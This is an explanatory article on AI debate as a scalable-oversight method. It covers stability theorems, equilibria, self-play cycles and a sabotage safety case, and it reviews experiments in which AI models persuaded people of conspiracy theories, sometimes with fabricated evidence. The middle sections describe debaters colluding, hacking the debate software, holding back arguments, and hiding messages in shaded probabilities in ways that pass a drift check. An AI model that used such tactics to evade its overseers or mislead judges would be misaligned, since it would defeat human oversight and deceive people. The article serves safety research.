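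With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, an honest Alice can secure at least 1/64, or about 0.0156, on each question that meets the conditions. If every question meets them, her average is also at least 1/64. An Alice who answers correctly 70% of the time gets at most 0.0109 plus η, so she would do better to answer truthfully if η is below about 0.0047. Theorem 6.2 uses this gap to draw a conclusion about equilibria.

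Soundness holds on average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee that Bob wins every debate in which Alice lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. A developer could use the payoff as a training signal, but not as proof that a particular answer is true.

### The 2026 correction

The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, relied on a faulty definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The original definition covered only a Bob who stays within some small ε of the truth on every subclaim, whatever answers the program has drawn for the earlier ones. An argument counted as stable if his error on the main claim was then smaller than ε.

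The difference matters if Bob's errors come in clusters. In the example of the 66 favourable drug trials, with ε = 10%, if each trial has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is only about 0.02%, so the argument easily counts as stable under the original definition. But Bob could say that there is a 39% chance that 17 trials, chosen at random, are all wrong, and a 61% chance that none are. Each trial still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but Bob is now off by 39 percentage points about the drug.

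The corrected definition uses the overall chance for each subclaim, so it covers this strategy. It also allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the main claim, whereas the original required them to shrink, so the stakes now grow by a factor of ρ each round. The original theorem guaranteed an honest Alice a payoff of (1 − ε)/*n* for an *n*-bit question. The corrected theorem guarantees 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which shrinks as the argument becomes less stable (larger ρ) or deeper (larger *d*).

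### A loss of usefulness or of safety

An honest Alice may fail to win with a true argument if the argument is fragile. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example because every step normally has to hold. When all *q* subclaims must be true, ρ equals *q*, and her guaranteed payoff is so small that splitting the claim is almost no better than searching the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to require stability where the steps depend on human judgement. When scientists combine the results of many studies, they often leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, which would be a reason for caution. This justifies the requirement well for the drug trials, but less well for mathematics and software, where people routinely rely on long chains of exact steps.

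Rejecting fragile arguments counts as a loss of usefulness because only the completeness part of the theorem needs stability. Bob can still limit Alice's payoff when she lies, however fragile her argument is. If she has no stable argument for the truth, she may earn little by being honest, but she can't reliably earn more by lying. Developers can also compare her average payoff with what an honest Alice should be able to secure. If it falls short, they know not to trust her answers.

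Usefulness and safety are harder to separate if developers try to make fragile arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that developers can do this by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, a method that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If eleven reports that a bridge cable is sound all repeat one inspector's reading, someone who treated them as independent would trust the conclusion too much, which is a safety problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how a judge could establish independence in general.

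Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge who ignores every suspicious argument is safe from lies but also rejects honest arguments. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020.

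Jacob Pfau asked in reply whether the result should still matter to people who hadn't realised that the problem was only one of completeness. Unlike a judge who distrusts every long argument, the protocol can accept one without anyone writing it out in full, provided that the argument is stable. It is uncertain how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more of these arguments by using independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without any example translations. It might correctly give a sentence's meaning but have no compact argument for it.

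She hoped for a protocol that could distinguish arguments where the debaters would know which part was false, if one were, from arguments where they wouldn't. An expert who can quickly dismiss any false lemma could then defend a long and fragile proof, but someone guessing where a factor lies could not defend their guess. Prover-estimator debate treats both arguments as fragile.

### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

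Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol in October 2026 that handles the same class of arguments without an estimator. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

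Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after *d* splits. With three levels of claims like the one about 66 of 99 trials, about 270 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. He doesn't need to know which trials are wrong or to calculate probabilities for every combination of 99 answers.

An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and repetition lets Bob expose a false answer to any individual question with high probability. This improves on prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee holds only on average. Fragile arguments still lose under the rules, even when they are true. The protocol already matches Li and colleagues' lower limit for black-box human judgement. They suggest that researchers could get around that limit by assuming something about how human judgement works, or by finding a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same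 problems as Alice, an ability their own protocol doesn't require.

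## Why honest play is supposed to be the equilibrium

Even if an honest debater can win, trained debaters may not be honest, because training moves a model towards whatever earns it reward. Honesty has to be the strategy that earns the most. The usual argument that it will be the best strategy comes from game theory. If honesty beats every lie, a debater who lies could do better by switching to honesty, so play can reach an equilibrium only when both debaters are honest. How much this guarantees depends on the size of honesty's advantage and on whether training reaches an equilibrium at all.

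### A game with three strategies

Suppose a debater can play in three ways:

- A watchful debater gives the true answer and checks its opponent's statements for lies.
- An unguarded debater gives the true answer but doesn't check.
- A liar defends a false answer.

A watchful debater beats a liar 80% of the time, and a liar beats an unguarded debater 80% of the time. Every other pairing is even. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, Alice's average scores are as follows, and Bob's are the same with the sign reversed.

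| Alice's strategy | Bob is watchful | Bob is unguarded | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unguarded | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Lying | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both debaters being watchful is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. If Alice starts lying, her score falls from 0 to −0.6, and if she stops checking, it stays at 0. Both being unguarded is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 0.6 by lying.

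In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating how the other will respond. The follower sees that strategy and gives the best reply. If Alice leads by lying, Bob will be watchful, and if she leads by being unguarded, he will lie. She gets −0.6 either way, so her best choice is to be watchful, which gets her 0.

For a real debate, developers would need to answer four separate questions:

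- Is there an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest?
- Is every equilibrium honest?
- Are debaters mostly honest when their play is only close to an equilibrium?
- Does training bring them there?

In the game above, honest equilibria exist, and no equilibrium involves lying. Kovařík and Carey point out that a player's average score is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Here that score is 0, and a debater who sometimes lies averages less than 0 against a watchful opponent. The same reasoning works whenever both sides have the same options and some honest strategy wins more than half its debates against every dishonest opponent and at least half against every honest one. If some lie does exactly as well as honesty, a dishonest equilibrium can exist alongside the honest one.

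### An equilibrium that hides the truth

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to the true answer, whatever the facts are. In feature debate, their simplified model, whether a debate is truth-promoting can depend on a single turn.

Suppose ten statements are each equally likely to be true or false, and the question is whether an odd number of them are true. The debaters know which are true. Each debater states a probability that the answer is yes, then they take turns revealing whether a statement is true. The debater whose probability is closer to the judge's final belief wins. With ten turns each, either debater can reveal all ten, so the only equilibrium is for both to give the true answer.

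With nine turns each, neither debater can reveal all ten facts alone. As long as one fact is hidden, the judge considers odd and even equally likely. A debater who answered "50%" can keep the judge at 50% by talking about something else. Both debaters know the right answer, but one who gave it would be 50 percentage points away from the judge's belief and would lose, so the only equilibrium is for both to say 50%.

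The judge can also be confident and wrong. Suppose each of ten facts has only a 1% chance of being true, but all ten are true. After each revelation, the judge expects no more true facts, so the next one reverses the judge's opinion. This gives whoever speaks last a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the speaking order. If the scores change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Irving and colleagues similarly propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles.

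Developers can run both checks without knowing the right answer, which makes them useful for hard questions. But the checks detect only instability, so the debate that stays at 50% would pass both.

### Comparisons with public discussion and markets

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth object that comparable human institutions don't tend towards truth. In public discussion, simple and appealing falsehoods often beat complicated truths. In Tyre's example, the case for the minimum wage fits into a few sentences, while the economic objection could take a slim textbook to explain. Whichever side is right, a longer argument gives an opponent more to attack.

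In an efficient market, the price of a good settles at the cost of producing one more unit. If customers expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get, the price still settles there, but factories make too many lollipops. Similarly, perfect debaters would settle on the most persuasive arguments, which lead reliably to the truth only if the judge is never more receptive to a falsehood than to its refutation. Tyre doubts that human judges meet this condition, but allows that the exceptions might be too rare to matter.

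The rules of the 2018 game address part of the objection. A debater loses if the opponent exposes one flaw, even if the debater also made several good points. In human competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Both AI debaters can also argue for the same answer, and Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish a statement once the other side shows that it is misleading. An honest debater with a textbook-length case therefore has to defend only the part its opponent attacks.

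This reply deals with the length of the argument, but it doesn't help if the judge gets the disputed page wrong. The lollipop example is about that kind of error, so it is an objection to single-step verifiability. The rule about flaws may also be hard for people to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Bob should lose, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point.

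### Play that is only close to an equilibrium

No practical system plays perfectly. Suppose both debaters in the table lie in 10% of their debates and are watchful in the rest. Either could gain 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 points by never lying. Training that stops once neither debater can gain more than 0.06 points could therefore leave both lying in 10% of their debates.

The result is worse if honesty has a smaller advantage. If a watchful debater beat a liar only 51% of the time, its average score would be 0.02, and two debaters who always lie would be within 0.02 points of an equilibrium. Honesty would still be the only exact equilibrium, but a developer would need very precise training to reach it.

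Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near an equilibrium will not intentionally mislead the judge, even if they sometimes miss arguments. They admit this is "far from a solid argument", and think much depends on how judges weigh a better argument against an exposed flaw. They also worry about debaters who expect to lose. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, which makes the average result worse but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater could gamble in the same way, either by looking for a subtle argument or by lying. Letting the judge give a graded score, instead of only naming a winner, would penalise gambles that make the average result worse.

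### Theorem 6.2

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result about approximate equilibria for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. As before, ρ measures how fragile her argument is, and *d* is the number of times she splits a claim. For a small number ε, Theorem 6.2 has these conditions:

- Alice has a strategy that correctly answers every claim that could arise, on all but a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.
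- Her argument has stability at most ρ, again on all but a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.
- Bob has enough computing power to reduce the error term η in Theorem 6.1 to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- The debaters are within α of a Stackelberg equilibrium that Alice leads, and α is less than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in *every* such approximate equilibrium, so the theorem rules out dishonest equilibria in addition to showing that honest ones exist.

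Alice has to be the leader because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. An honest Alice loses nothing by committing first, since she can secure her payoff whatever strategy Bob plays.

The 5ε comes from comparing Alice's payoffs from honest and dishonest play. She could average at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ by answering honestly, where the 2ε allows for questions that fail one of the first two conditions. If she is wrong on a share γ of questions, some possible Bob can limit her to (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The actual Bob may do worse than that by α, and Alice may also accept a payoff α below her best. She can therefore stay dishonest only if γ is less than 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε.

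The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, *d* = 2 and ε = 1%, it guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but only if her argument is too fragile on at most one question in 6,400 and the debaters are within about 0.00016 points of an equilibrium. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 1/η², which is about 41 million here. If Alice splits her claim ten times instead of twice, her argument can be too fragile on at most one question in about 420 million.

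These limits are tight because an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is small enough that a few large losses on unsuitable questions could wipe it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Theorem 6.2 as weaker than Theorem 6.1, where only the completeness part requires Alice to be able to answer the subclaims. They attribute the difference to how they defined the terms.

### Whether training gets there

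The theorem describes equilibria and doesn't show that training finds them. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, should converge on optimal play. They took some hope from its success in Go, chess and other games, but described a cycle that could prevent it in debate:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies.
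2. With no lies left to catch, they forget how to catch them.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

The table shows why this could happen. Watchful and unguarded debaters score the same against an honest opponent, so two honest debaters gain nothing by staying watchful. If Bob is unguarded in 60% of his debates and watchful in the rest, Alice can gain an average of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 points by lying. Lying then becomes more common until watchful debaters score higher than unguarded ones again.

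One remedy is to have each debater also face a pool of older versions of its opponent, some of which still lie. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against such a pool, but later versions didn't need one. Irving and colleagues note that a pool doesn't always prevent cycles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update of Alice. If she starts lying after a long honest period, he has a chance to relearn how to catch her before her next update rewards the lie.

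The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using one model for both sides solves most of this problem, but speaking order can still favor one side. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won on 90.4% of images when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Developers could have both debaters speak at once, run each debate in both orders, or give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go.

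Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it works) from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. In the factoring example, Bob could discover the lie but still couldn't name a factor.

Finally, the game has to stay zero-sum, or the debaters may cover for each other. Kovařík and Carey describe this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", and warn that penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate could also encourage such bargains. In a zero-sum game, Bob can't profit from the deal unless Alice loses, even if they debate many times. Demski's scoring isn't zero-sum, so it lacks this protection.

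The scoring rule protects developers only while it is in force. Irving and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable Alice might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by exposing the attempt if he did so before it succeeded.

### From winning debates to honesty in use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. It sends out a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument makes four main claims:

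| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and evidence that the models have explored the best arguments | Models may deliberately avoid some arguments |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Systematic human errors and fragile arguments |
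| The share of errors stays small in use | Continued training on debates about the agent's real work | This comes too late where a few errors do great harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can do, and analysis of possible attacks | Subtle sabotage, or coordination between runs |

When performance stops improving, developers know only that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to either model no longer help. At a global equilibrium, no change would help. The difference matters if exploration hacking has kept a good argument out of training. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that she wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

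The argument that equilibrium play is accurate relies on comparing debate with a process that would take far too much computation to run. In it, the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges assess every path. If this process is mostly right and debate gives the same answers, debate is mostly right too. But obfuscated arguments could make the answers differ, because the exhaustive process would expose flaws that real debaters can't find. The process itself could also be wrong if the judges are biased or the arguments are ambiguous. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a debater could define a word differently in different subclaims.

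Theorem 6.2 supplies part of the proof this argument needs. It doesn't show that the arguments an AI researcher would use are stable, and the safety case included no evidence on that point.

Even an agent that passes these tests will make some errors. If 1% of its actions are bad, a run of 1,000 actions will include about ten bad ones, and the developers have to show that sabotage would require many more. But an average of 1% could mean that one run in a hundred is bad from start to finish. To catch a change in behaviour early, the developers would hold debates about all the agent's answers and actions and retrain the agent every few steps. They would also hold several debates about the final paper and use it only if it passed every time.

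Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument for safety on this basis, though they are hopeful about better techniques. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is much less hopeful about the wider problem. In August 2026, he debated Irving, who helped write both the 2018 proposal and the safety-case sketch. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expected the alignment of superhuman systems to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement. Their dispute matters because much of the evidence for a safety case has to come from institutions. A company has to test its judges, keep retraining the agent, and follow its own deployment rules.

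### Correct verdicts that reveal something else

An agent can also use correct answers to pass on information that its developers don't want it to disclose. Suppose a debater has to name one cracked bolt on a bridge that has cracked bolts on both sides. It can send a hidden message by naming one on the left for "yes" or one on the right for "no", and its answer is correct either way.

Holland and colleagues study this problem in the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states the probability of each uncertain answer. The judge tolerates very small misstatements, because nobody can detect them reliably. Alice can therefore raise every probability by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true, and lower them all by Δ if it is false. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the hidden fact is whether neglected maintenance caused the damage.

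The effect on the verdict is small. *K* again measures how strongly errors in the probabilities affect the final answer. When *K* = 1, Alice can shift every probability by up to 1/2,400 (about 0.04 percentage points). If Bob is honest, her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that an accurate calculation would end in "yes".

A single shift reveals almost nothing, but the shifts add up. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to learn about the hidden fact. With shifts of 1/2,400, reaching that share takes on the order of six million steps. The protocol accepts shading every figure, even though this isn't honest in the everyday sense, and a reward for winning doesn't discourage it.

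Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady drift in Alice's figures over many steps. With *K* = 1 and a window of 10,000 steps, an Alice who shifts every figure by 1/15,000 or more would win at most one debate in 150. An Alice who doesn't shift her figures would still win at least 60% of debates in which the true answer is "yes". A longer window takes the judge more work to check, and the guarantee covers only this way of leaking information. An Alice who raised some figures and lowered others in a prearranged pattern could keep her average error close to zero and pass the check.

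## Experiments in which AI argues for falsehoods without an opponent

The listener claim is about how people respond to a single speaker, so testing it requires experiments. In a fair test, equally skilled speakers argue for and against the same kinds of claims, and each listener is randomly assigned a side to hear. AI models make this easier because one model can argue either side.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

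*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. The first version, published in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered three of them.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the participant rated the theory again. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. One participant suspected that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's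 behaviour. Their confidence rose from 49 to 99 after OpenAI's GPT-4o supported the theory with fabricated evidence.

Participants could challenge the AI themselves, but nobody else argued against it. The published methods don't mention a rule against looking things up. The researchers used an AI system with live web search to judge whether the chosen theories were true. It rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

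The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | AI promotes the theory | AI debunks the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI changed people's belief in the conspiracy theory about as much when promoting it as when debunking it. The samples were large enough to rule out a big advantage for debunking, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. In the fourth experiment, which compared newer models, promoting the theory had a larger effect than debunking it with Claude and Grok, but a smaller one with Gemini.

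The participants showed no sign of noticing that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's arguments slightly stronger when it promoted a theory (4.1 out of 5) than when it debunked one (3.8). They also thought it gave them more new information when it promoted a theory.

Debunking produced more large changes in belief than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard a theory debunked moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard one promoted. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because the average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points. But the pattern recurred in the fourth experiment, and it suggests that arguing for the truth more often gets people to abandon a false belief altogether, while arguing for a falsehood more often persuades them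 only that it might be true.

### Making the speaker stick to the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The share of false statements in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It became roughly two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but its effectiveness at debunking them hardly changed.

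The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and accounted for much of the drop. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

It could do this because a speaker can mislead with true statements, by picking suspicious facts and leaving out their innocent explanations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments. The dishonest debater in feature debate can use the same tactic.

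One model in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory researchers asked it to promote, even without an instruction to be accurate. It argued against the theory in 63% of conversations, openly refused in 16%, and tried to promote it in only 21%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

These results are good news for developers who want to stop their models from spreading falsehoods, but they don't support the listener claim, which compares speakers of equal skill. A model that changes sides or declines to lie isn't making the best available case for the falsehood. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly argued for falsehoods when instructed to, and people believed them.

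### Corrections and sharing

Before leaving the study, participants who had heard an AI promote a theory read a notice that it had probably given them false information. A second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard a theory debunked also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted afterward.

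The falsehoods were therefore easy to correct, at least straight away. But the second AI had large advantages that the first AI lacked. Participants knew that the first AI had probably misled them, and the second AI had the whole transcript and the first AI's secret instructions.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically clear. In conversations where the models did as instructed, debunking shifted people's posts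 about three times as far as promotion did.

This is the clearest advantage for the truth in the four experiments. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. But the posts were hypothetical, and the people who held back had still come to believe the theory more strongly. The changes in belief are more relevant to debate, because a judge's verdict depends on what the judge believes.

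### Political persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political opinions can be much larger but are a less direct test, because researchers can't mark a policy as true or false, only the factual claims used to support it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, checked such claims in a study of 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 political positions. The participants could reply, but no opponent took part.

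An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate.

The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

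The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on past conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |

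Instructing the most persuasive models to supply facts also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

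The evidence suggests that lying doesn't persuade people better than telling the truth. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than the same model under the ordinary instruction to supply facts. That was a weak test, since the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, it is more likely that large numbers of claims persuade people, and that a model making many claims gets more of them wrong. Rewarding the models for persuasion was enough to make them say false things, even without a reward for falsehood.

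### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best human speakers researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, AI models and people argued for the same ten positions on British policy. Each spoke to a separate listener, with no opponent, and the listener didn't know whether the speaker was a person or an AI.

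The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

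| Speaker | Number of people | Shift in listeners' agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | 12.9 |

The AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, its factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The 2018 debate game already limits debaters to short statements, which should remove most of this advantage, but judges would still face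 a speaker as persuasive as a well-coached champion.

As in the 2025 study, the positions were neither true nor false, so only the results about the supporting claims bear on the listener claim. Listeners were very bad at noticing false supporting claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and neither this study nor the 2025 study had listeners check any claims before giving their final opinion.

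When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human speakers' effect was no longer detectable.

### Questions with known answers

Answering quiz questions is closer to judging a debate, because there is a correct answer to find. Quiz questions also provide the best evidence for the listener claim.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions and banned web searches and AI tools. In the main experiment, which had 1,242 participants, people working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

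True arguments had a clear advantage when measured by the share of answers they could change. Without the AI, 29.8% of answers were wrong, and true arguments removed 41% of those errors. False arguments spoiled only 22% of the answers that would have been right. False arguments still produced the larger overall change, 15.1 points against 12.2, because far more answers would have been right than wrong without the AI. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, true arguments removed 34% of errors and false arguments spoiled 23% of right answers.

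People also became warier of false arguments as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its rate for right answers did not clearly decline.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants, mostly American students, first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They weren't allowed to use outside sources, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted doing so. An AI then argued for an assigned answer to some of the questions. It persuaded 81% of those who had initially disagreed with its answer when that answer was true, and 71% when it was false.

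Almost all of that difference came from people who were already confident. The truth had an estimated advantage of about 1 percentage point when participants had been 50% confident in their answer, and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident. People who were confident in a correct answer were hard to talk out of it, but those who were confident in a wrong one gave way almost as readily as people who were unsure.

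Some of truth's advantage came from models conceding when they had to defend a falsehood. Across all the questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. For example, one question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. When conversations with concessions were excluded, truth's overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained.

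Conversation seems to matter too. When the AI named an answer without giving reasons, people who got no feedback on their answers accepted 25% of its true answers and 32% of its false ones. So the true answers weren't more believable by themselves, but gained their advantage when somebody had to explain them and respond to questions.

People arguing in the AI's place showed a larger gap, succeeding 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. Their success rate was 26% when they defended a false answer they had rejected, compared with 43% for a false answer they had originally given. This fits the objection by Carro and colleagues that a speaker who believes a falsehood can defend it better than one who is lying.

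Jones and colleagues found little evidence that people learn to recognize an unreliable speaker without feedback. In one experiment, an AI argued for the wrong answer four times in a row and then tried to change the participant's mind on a fifth question. It succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right all four times. Participants trusted the unreliable AI less only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question.

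### Does the listener claim hold?

Truth is not, as a general rule, easier to defend than falsehood when an AI argues to people without an opponent. In the first two conspiracy experiments, the AI was about as persuasive on the false side as on the true side, and the confidence intervals leave room for only a small advantage for the truth. The political experiments suggest that this is because listeners respond to the number of factual claims they hear and can't tell during a conversation which ones are false.

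There is good support for a narrower version of the premise, that people resist a falsehood better when they already know enough to be confident of the truth. This would explain why true arguments corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than false arguments overturned right ones. It is also consistent with the conspiracy experiments, which deliberately recruited people who were unsure.

The narrower version offers little help to debate. Developers would use debate for questions that the judge can't answer alone, and such a judge resembles the participants with 50% confidence, for whom the truth had an advantage of about 1 point. Any larger advantage for truth on these questions would have to come from the opponent, and none of these experiments included one.

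## What persuasion without an opponent leaves unmeasured

If an AI can persuade unsure people of falsehoods about as easily as of truths, the listener claim fails for those people. Debate could still work with those people as judges, because they would also hear an opponent answer the false case. Experiments with a single speaker don't measure how persuasive a case remains after an opponent has answered it.

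### Adding an opponent to the arithmetic

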